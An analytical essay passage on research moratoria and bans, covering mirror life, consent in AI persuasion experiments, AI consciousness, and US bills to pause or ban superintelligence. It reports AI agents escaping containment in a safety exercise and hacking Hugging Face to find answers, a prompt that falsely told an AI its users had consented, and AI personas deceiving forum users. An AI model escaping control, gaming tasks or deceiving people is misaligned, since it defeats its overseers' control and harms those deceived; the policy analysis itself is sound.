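As a place to draw the line, the mirror ribosome only partly meets its proponents' own tests. The line is clear, but a mirror ribosome in a test tube cannot infect anybody, so its moral weight comes entirely from what somebody might build with it. Reproduction has moral weight of its own, since a cell that cannot multiply cannot spread, but it comes so late in the research that a careless or malicious researcher could cross that line in one step. Because the morally important lines come late, anyone who wants a margin of safety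 has to accept an earlier line that looks slightly arbitrary.

The group's complaint that the *Science* article says little about precursors is only partly fair. Adamala and colleagues recommend preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They also name research that should continue, including work on individual mirror proteins and most research on ordinary synthetic cells. But they do not mention the mirror ribosome, which would make a full set of mirror proteins much easier to produce. One laboratory has already developed parts of a mirror ribosome.

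The synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026), who quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is nevertheless proving difficult because scientists still have to decide where to draw the line.

### When downstream harm has supported a ban

The weapons conventions and the mirror-life proposal suggest three conditions for prohibiting research or development because of the harm it could lead to: the damage would be extreme and irreversible, people would lose little legitimate benefit, and everyone could tell what was prohibited.

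The first condition weakens the usual argument for a moratorium, which is that people may know more later. When a wrong decision to resume could permanently ruin ecosystems, even a small chance of making that mistake may outweigh the research's potential benefits. Chemical weapons fit this condition less well. The deaths they cause are horrible and irreversible, but the harm from an attack does not spread around the world by itself, and conventional bombs have killed far more people.

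The case for the chemical weapons ban depends more on the second condition. Because the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose, it leaves almost every peaceful use of chemistry alone, and members mainly give up a way of attacking people. A less extreme catastrophe can justify a ban that sacrifices so little. The loss from banning mirror bacteria is more open to dispute. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) argues that discussion has concentrated on the dangers and that there are exciting opportunities too. Adamala and colleagues reply in effect that other methods could make the same molecules, which is persuasive until somebody finds an important use that only a living mirror cell can serve. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA research in 1974 would have failed this condition badly. It would have deprived the world of genetically engineered insulin, among much else, to prevent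 epidemics that were probably never going to happen.

The third condition affects whether a ban can last. A ban defined by the purpose of the research is clear in principle, but enforcing it requires inspectors, as the Soviet programme showed. A physical object such as a mirror genome is easier to recognise, but only if the law names it before somebody makes it. Drafters of bills against superintelligence must also name what they are banning before it exists, and superintelligence is much less tangible than a genome.

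These conditions can justify a prohibition without an end date, but they do not settle whether it should have an exit condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't need one, because no discovery about nerve gas would make it acceptable to attack people with it. The case against mirror bacteria rests on claims about immunity, nutrients and predators, any of which could turn out to be wrong. A conditional prohibition suits such a case better than the unconditional wording of the American funding ban, provided someone is responsible for deciding when the evidence is good enough to lift it.

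## Who might be experimented on without consent in AI research?

Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) made an early argument for restricting AI research in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They noted that laws ban or restrict some medical and psychological experiments because the experiments might harm participants, who are moral patients. They also cited what they called moratoriums on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which exist because of what such weapons could do to humanity. They argued that research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability or more, is likewise unethical "without careful safety design in advance".

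They gave two reasons. An AGI that could improve itself might outcompete people for basic resources and drive humanity to extinction. It might also be able to feel pain, especially if its designers modelled it on humans, and many experiments on it would then be wrong.

Yampolskiy and Fox treat these two objections as one by giving both the same remedy. Careful safety design might prevent extinction, but an AI that did exactly what its designers wanted could still suffer. Elsewhere they recommend building machines that feel no pain, but they don't make that a condition of allowing the research. The two concerns can even conflict. Sealing an AI off from the outside world, which they discuss, protects people but might be cruel to a being with interests of its own.

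Neither objection depends on consent. The people whom an AGI might kill appear in the paper as potential victims, not as unwilling research subjects. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have no end date, so "moratoriums" is the wrong word for them. The paper's proposal is closer to a conditional prohibition, because good enough safety design would lift it. A blog post from the same year, *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy, 2013), adds cloning and research on great apes to the precedents. It calls AGI research unethical without the qualification about safety design, though it would exempt work on safety and control.

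### Review boards for AI

Both texts propose boards like those that review medical research. Experts would decide whether a project was narrow AI, such as a program that sorts mail, or might lead to AGI. Under the paper's proposal, projects that might lead to AGI could face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban.

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes a detailed design for a board to review AI research, because people who had called for such boards had rarely said how they should work. Jordan draws on three kinds of American committee, which review research involving human subjects, animals and biological hazards. Her main model is the biosafety committee, which grew out of the controversy over recombinant DNA. AI projects would fall into four risk groups, and a national committee would review the most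 dangerous. One member would speak for the AI systems, as a vet speaks for laboratory animals on the animal research committees. She thinks AIs should join the committee once they are autonomous enough.

Each of Jordan's models protects a different party, so her design separates the interests that Yampolskiy and Fox combined. Her committee could tell a laboratory to contain a risky system, but it would not rule on the overall value of AI research, so it could not decide whether anyone should be building AGI.

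### Experiments on users

People can be subjects of AI research in the ordinary sense. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a week-long experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users in January 2012. An algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts people saw in their News Feed. The researchers made it omit some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user. For two control groups, the algorithm omitted posts at random.

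People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but the researchers had set out to learn whether they could change people's emotions, and they reported that people were affected "without their awareness".

The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This claim is weak. The Common Rule, the main American regulation on human subjects research, normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, duration and foreseeable risks, and to tell subjects that they may leave at any time. Accepting a general policy does not inform users of a particular experiment, so they cannot choose to leave it.

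No ethics board stopped the Facebook study, because none had to review it. Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but its board decided the work fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook as a private company. He called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of consent, but he defended the decision to publish. *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) asked the journal and two US regulators to set ethical rules for such research. It also reported that Cornell had committed to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded work.

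A board might have waived consent, as federal rules allow for some minimal-risk studies, but someone other than the experimenters would have had to decide that the risk was minimal.

In the second case, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed in April 2025 that University of Zurich researchers had secretly experimented on its members. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that from November 2024 to March 2025 the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts to see whether they could change people's minds. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments. The most persuasive version, which tailored its arguments to each user, had a success rate of 18%.

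Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI read users' old posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this step, which told the AI that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and the wording suggests that the researchers knew this.

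The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Their university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed it.

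The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future studies. According to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised, and Reddit increased its efforts to check that users are human.

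Two studies cast doubt on the claim that consent would have made the research impossible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) warned people at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Volunteers warned this way may be harder to persuade than people arguing on a forum, so the results may be less realistic. But researchers accept a similar loss of realism whenever they study only volunteers.

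| Study | What researchers did | What people had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Hid some emotional posts from News Feeds | A general data policy |
| Zurich, 2024–2025 | Posted AI arguments under false identities | Nothing to do with the study |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Concealed whether a conversation partner was an AI | Taking part in a study |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Tested hidden persuasion by AI over eight weeks | A study that might expose them to persuasion |

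The lack of consent in the first two studies is a reason to enforce the existing ban, not to pause research on AI and persuasion. The moderators of the Reddit forum made a similar distinction. They offered to help researchers who asked first, and they did not object in the same way to OpenAI testing its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, because OpenAI was not experimenting on anyone.

Enforcement is weakest for companies. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies support, so an American company that pays for its own experiments can often avoid it. Extending the rule to every company test would go too far. The Facebook study was formally one of many tests of the News Feed, and minor changes such as a new font don't need informed consent. A narrower rule could cover tests designed to change people's moods or beliefs without their knowledge. The Zurich case shows that enforcement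 can also be weak at universities if their ethics committees can only give advice.

### AI systems

The second possible subject is the AI itself. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears an "explosion" of suffering because conscious machines could one day far outnumber humans. He argues that nobody should risk a large, irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Without an accepted theory of consciousness or of machine suffering, nobody can calculate this risk, and he considers it unethical to take incalculable risks this large.

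An experiment that made a machine suffer would itself do harm, whatever the researchers learned from it. But the argument for permanently banning experiments on unwilling people assumes that there is someone to wrong, and nobody knows whether that is true of machines. Evidence that machines can suffer would make a strong case for a standing ban on making them suffer, while evidence that they cannot would remove the objection entirely. Because new evidence could change the decision, a pause makes sense even though the possible harm lies in the research itself. In the earlier model of when to pause, the chance that the system can suffer would replace the chance that the research is unsafe.

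Metzinger wants a continuing review of the evidence, which could end the moratorium before 2050 or extend it. Researchers would need to gather that evidence without creating the suffering the moratorium is meant to prevent, and he offers a partial way to do so. He identifies four necessary conditions for suffering, including that a being is conscious and that it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences pain as its own. Blocking any one of the four would prevent suffering, so engineers might be able to rule it out without a complete theory of consciousness. But Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering could be the first to produce it. Cloning raised a similar problem, but scientists can also study suffering in humans and animals.

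The moratorium could cover much more than laboratories that study machine consciousness. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) endorses an argument by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1%. A company that accepted this estimate and still trained a more capable model would arguably be knowingly risking the creation of a conscious system. A company that never investigated the question might escape the moratorium, which would give developers a reason to avoid investigating it.

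*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower recommendation against intentionally building conscious AI, at least until people better understand the risks and benefits. It also calls for more research on how to test for consciousness. It judges that the worst outcome would be for society to believe wrongly that AIs are not conscious, and the next worst would be to believe wrongly that they are. By 2025 Metzinger thought this second mistake might be the more immediate danger, and he suggested forbidding chatbots to call themselves "I".

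Other proposals set conditions instead of calling for a halt. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), ask organisations to commit voluntarily to five principles:

- **Objectives:** Research should give priority to preventing AI suffering and understanding the risks and benefits of AI consciousness.
- **Development:** Organisations should build conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to minimise suffering.
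- **Pace:** They should proceed in gradual stages and consult outside experts.
- **Sharing knowledge:** They should be open about their work, except where this would help irresponsible people.
- **Communication:** They should avoid overconfident or misleading claims about AI consciousness.

The second principle permits work that Metzinger would stop. It is a good way to learn if organisations keep their promises, but a voluntary commitment does not bind those that decline to make it.

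Companies can also restrict how people treat existing systems. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them from November 2026. The ban applies only in extreme cases. It is an easy precaution, but it exempts research and so does not address harm done during research.

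Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot (2026) reports that he has also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That second argument concerns what developers teach their models, and developers could stop making systems that might suffer without teaching models anything about welfare. His claim that AIs do not suffer would undermine Metzinger's moratorium if it were certain. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) also rejects the moratorium, arguing that it rests on a category error. Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can be conscious, in which case the pause would protect nobody. Others disagree, and without an accepted theory of consciousness, it is as hard to justify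 confidence that machines do not suffer as confidence that they do.

Asking the AI for permission would not solve the problem, because developers can train a model to agree. Metzinger also cites the philosopher Adrià Moret's point that an advanced system might try to convince people it was conscious to gain moral consideration. If AIs turn out to be moral patients, limits on harm like those proposed for great apes would protect them better than asking for their consent.

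### Everyone

In interviews since 2013, Yampolskiy has made an argument about consent that his early work left out. He calls the development of advanced AI an experiment on eight billion people and says they cannot give informed consent because nobody can explain or predict what such a system will do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. If Yampolskiy is right, companies could not solve this problem by asking permission, because they could not tell people what they were agreeing to.

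Unpredictability does not always rule out consent, however. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug accept that it may have dangers nobody has thought of. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers need to disclose only the hazards they can reasonably expect. An adult could likewise knowingly accept that a new AI might kill them in some unforeseen way. The greater difficulty is that everyone would have to agree, so a single refusal would prevent the experiment, and young children could not consent at all. That obstacle is permanent, but AI may become more predictable. Better ways of explaining and controlling it would weaken Yampolskiy's argument, unless he is also right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence.

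The rule against experimenting on people without consent protects research subjects, and the public is only sometimes a subject of AI research. When a company releases a chatbot to study how people respond, its users are subjects, much as Facebook's were. If some harms appear only when a technology is in wide use, as in the economist Joshua Gans's model, releasing it is the experiment. But if a superintelligence escaped and killed people, its developers would not have been using those people to learn anything. Russell's comparison to Russian roulette fits this case better, because the victims are endangered but not studied. The same is true of people who live near a virus laboratory, whose lack of consent matters but does not by itself make the research wrong.

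A virus experiment that goes to plan doesn't affect the people living nearby, but a superintelligence that worked as intended would probably change everybody's life. This difference supports Yampolskiy's argument, because it gives people a claim to a say in the decision even if the system is safe. But citizens have the same kind of claim over a new constitution, and it entitles each of them to vote on it, not to block it alone.

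If everyone were a research subject, a democratic decision could not replace individual consent, because a majority cannot authorise doctors to experiment on an unwilling minority. If the public were bystanders, as in virus research, a vote could help to justify the risk, but only for the voters' own country. Anyone who would be satisfied by public approval has therefore given up the strict comparison with human experimentation. They have also given up its argument for a permanent ban, because they would accept a pause that a vote could end. The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research is a pause of this kind, but a Navajo person could still refuse to give a sample if the Nation lifted it, whereas nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence.

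The argument from consent may also rule out too much, as it did when applied to driving. The printing press, electricity and social media had unpredictable effects on huge numbers of people who never agreed to them. Yampolskiy can reply that none of these was likely to kill everyone, but he would then be objecting to the size of the harm rather than the lack of consent. Even if every living adult accepted a 10% risk of extinction, many people would still object, on behalf of children and later generations.

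A ban on AI would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might die without treatments that AI could have discovered. Yampolskiy reasonably answers that the consent rule limits what researchers may do to people and has never required anyone to carry out an experiment because others might benefit. That answer is less persuasive when the risk is small, since it would let one person's refusal block a treatment for everyone else.

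An engineer who believes that the benefits of superintelligence are worth a 10% chance of death may accept that risk for herself, as a volunteer in a drug trial does, but she has no right to accept it for other people without their consent.

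## Do current proposals on advanced AI ask for a pause or a ban?

Most public proposals to halt advanced AI include a way for the work to resume, even when their supporters call them bans. The main exception is part of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had rules in place.

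### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

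The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories use the six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Musk, who signed the letter, founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. Most signatories were asking other people to stop their work, unlike the biologists who halted their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a narrower halt, covering only superintelligence. Unlike a six-month pause, which expires automatically, its prohibition would continue until there was scientific consensus and public support for lifting it.

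### Companies that would stop if others did

AI companies have also promised to stop or pause development under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three of these promises. In 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in similar circumstances.

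These promises are moratoria that have not started. Each company judges when the danger is great enough to stop and when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to stop late and resume early. Sanders's office complains that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its words.

Executives have also made their support for a pause conditional on what competitors do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor ..." to slow down if other countries also did. In June Anthropic said that the world should have the option to pause. That would require the means of stopping, such as ways to check that rivals had stopped, but would leave the decision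 for later. In July laboratory staff published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei called for a slowdown.

If every developer waits for the others, a pause never begins. A government can solve that problem at home by ordering all its companies to stop at once, but it cannot order foreign companies to do so. Civil-society groups have therefore called for a global moratorium, and some campaigners have drafted treaties. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

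Anthropic's lobbying has raised doubts about how much power it wants governments to have to stop AI. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A company can consistently want an international slowdown and oppose a national veto over its products. But if Hashim is right about the draft, Anthropic has asked for the option to pause while promoting a law that would weaken the federal government's ability to use that option.

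### A moratorium with the same exit as a ban

Sanders's first attempt to halt AI by law was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium "shall not be lifted" before then, according to the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, and the new law must expressly terminate it.

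The bill's exit condition adds very little, because Congress could also end a standing ban by passing a law. By calling the measure a "moratorium", the sponsors do tell later legislators that they expect construction to resume, and what they want to happen first. But if Congress remained deadlocked over AI, as it has been for years, construction would stay halted, much as the whaling moratorium has continued because members of the International Whaling Commission cannot agree to lift it.

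### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Their announcement cited recent cases in which AI systems had got out of their developers' control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

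Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal to develop or deploy:

- It has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

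The bill would also prohibit systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article that quotes the text. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

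The pause would cover "advanced AI development". It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

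An individual who broke the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face dissolution, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

Like the American pause on virus research that began in 2014, the bill's pause ends when the government adopts a policy, whether or not anyone has shown that the work is safe. A president who wanted AI development to resume could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules. One who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department unfinished, as successive health secretaries prolonged the halt in IVF research funding by not replacing the ethics board. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for the department. A deadline would make the pause harder to prolong, but it would also make weak rules more likely because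 officials would be in a hurry.

### Would the ban reach existing systems?

The bill's first definition of superintelligence covers less advanced systems than its name suggests. Roll Call notes that the term generally refers to AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence, the stage at which a machine would equal human reasoning. The bill would ban even systems that merely match people. It also applies to systems that do so across "a broad range" of tasks, whereas the 2025 statement refers to virtually all tasks. The sponsors' summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A model that outperforms most people at translation, programming and exam questions but cannot manage a small shop for a month might be superintelligent under one reading but not another.

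Reason's main objection concerns the precursor traits. In their press release for the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories are already developing.

The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, as the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment showed. The researchers chose to deceive people in that case, but the bill, as Roll Call describes it, applies to what a system can do. The bill also prohibits possession, so someone who had downloaded such a model could break the law by keeping it.

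Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This makes the vague definitions more dangerous for developers, who often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Anyone who trains a model more capable than the last one knows it may have one of the six traits, so a prosecutor could argue that the training run itself was reckless.

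The closest thing to a reply from the sponsors came before Reason published its objection, when Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". This answers the charge that the bill would stop AI altogether, but leaves open whether the leading chatbots would be legal. The sponsors' summary provides a partial defence, since a department that can supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities might let a company keep a model once it had removed them. Removing hacking ability would be much easier than removing research ability, which comes from the same general skill at programming and reasoning that makes the models useful.

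Sanders and Casar may have intended the wording to reach this far. In the September announcement, Casar described existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and said that Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control. If they want some current systems withdrawn, the wording serves that aim, and the problem is instead the title, which describes a future technology.

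The definitions also determine how much the pause differs from a ban. The pause is meant to let advanced AI resume under supervision, which is possible only if the ban leaves some advanced systems for the department to approve. If today's best models already have a precursor trait, the ban would cover them, and developers could return only to weaker or more specialised systems when the pause ended. A bill drafted as a ban on one technology and a pause on another would then work mostly as a ban on both. Defining the precursor traits more narrowly would keep the pause distinct from the ban.

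### A permanent ban or a high bar?

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an American AI agency, supports the bill's temporary pause more than its permanent ban. He thinks a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its developers intend. He opposes a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he considers too broad, and warns that the United States would fall behind if it imposed a ban alone.

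He also thinks that the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure AI against people, and that this would let authoritarians manipulate the rules. This worry is serious because the penalties are so severe that a government could destroy a company it disliked by choosing a test on which the company's model matched a human.

Marcus recommends alternative wording by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build more powerful general systems "only if and when" they demonstrated "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there was enough alignment, control and oversight. Marcus prefers this wording because it gives companies an incentive to meet the standard, whereas only an act of Congress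 could undo the permanent ban.

Aguirre's wording is a conditional prohibition that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Unlike the 2025 statement, it gives an authority the job of deciding whether the developer has met that burden. It would probably stop more work at the start than a ban confined to true superintelligence, since it applies to anything beyond today's frontier. Its weakness is that it depends on the authority's judgment. Officials who lacked expertise, or were under pressure to help their country win a race, might accept a poor demonstration. Under a permanent ban, the same mistake would require a public vote by both houses of Congress. Someone who thinks a wrong approval could be fatal has a reason to want the slower procedure, even if it also delays a correct approval.

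Marcus's argument about falling behind is weaker than his argument about incentives, because a pause of several years, which he is willing to consider, would also let other countries catch up. The bill instructs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the American restrictions would not wait for other countries to agree. Sanders defended this approach by comparing it to nuclear arms control, pointing out in an interview with Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That precedent supports a treaty more than acting alone, because Reagan and Gorbachev gave up weapons together.

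Supporters have not always distinguished the two halves of the bill either. On the day of the announcement, Sanders posted a call for "an immediate global PAUSE on advanced AI development", which Marcus considered a defensible part of the proposal. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". This is a good argument for stopping now, but not for a law with no exit condition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

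### Banning AI that builds better AI

In November 2026 Casar turned to a narrower target, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI". He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support.

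Despite the slogan, Casar described something closer to a pause. He said that recursive self-improvement should not go "unabated" until "we have better control on the situation". This is a condition for lifting the restriction, but it is vague, and he did not say who would decide when it was met. Representative Ro Khanna had already proposed a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a broader bill to regulate the industry, as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported in September.

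When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill is not much help, because according to Reason it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, separates two ideas that a new bill would need to keep apart. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, which is already happening, and notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, which needs no human intervention.

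A law against full automation of research would not affect today's systems, since people still set research priorities and choose which results to pursue. But a company might avoid it by keeping one employee to approve decisions that the AI had effectively made. The law might also apply too late. The institute warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards, and this could happen while people were still nominally in charge. A law against any AI that "greatly" speeds up research would apply earlier, but it would also restrict ordinary programming tools. Drafters could instead limit the share of research decisions that a developer may delegate, or how fast its models may improve, but inspectors would need the company's internal records to check either one.

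### The request to pause cryptography research

According to an early December 2026 Digg summary of a New York Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a narrower pause, on their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and state secrets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that after these disclosures the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

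On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. It did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The harm that the NSA fears would occur only when someone uses a weakness in a cipher, not when someone finds it. No end date or exit condition for the requested pause has become public, but an obvious condition would be that banks, companies and governments have replaced the vulnerable systems, since publishing an attack on those systems would then do little damage. A moratorium is usually meant to allow time to learn whether an activity is dangerous, but here the danger is already known and the delay would give defenders time to prepare.

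The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. In an article published in December, she favoured careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point is stronger for research on ciphers than for many other kinds of dangerous research. Pausing work on a new virus keeps it from being created, but a flaw in a cipher exists whether or not Anthropic looks for it, and a foreign intelligence service that found it first would keep quiet. Defenders also need to know which systems are weak so they can replace them.

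Even so, a short delay could help if the two companies are well ahead of everyone else. Upgrading the world's encryption takes years, and each new attack discovered in the meantime could leak. Whether to pause depends largely on how soon others would make the same discoveries. The NSA may know more about that than outsiders do, but it also benefits from knowing about flaws nobody else has found. Its request to keep a small team working suggests it wanted control over the research as well as time.

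### The law in December 2026

No American law pauses or bans the development of advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been introduced but not passed, and Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

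President Donald Trump opposes international limits on AI. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described its development as a race with China that the United States was winning. Cappelletti notes that Trump's resistance to greater oversight has put him at odds with Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

But Trump's administration does control some releases. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The United States therefore paused the use of two models for nineteen days, but not the development of others. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Trump therefore mainly opposes limits that other countries would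 help set, or that Congress would make binding on the president.

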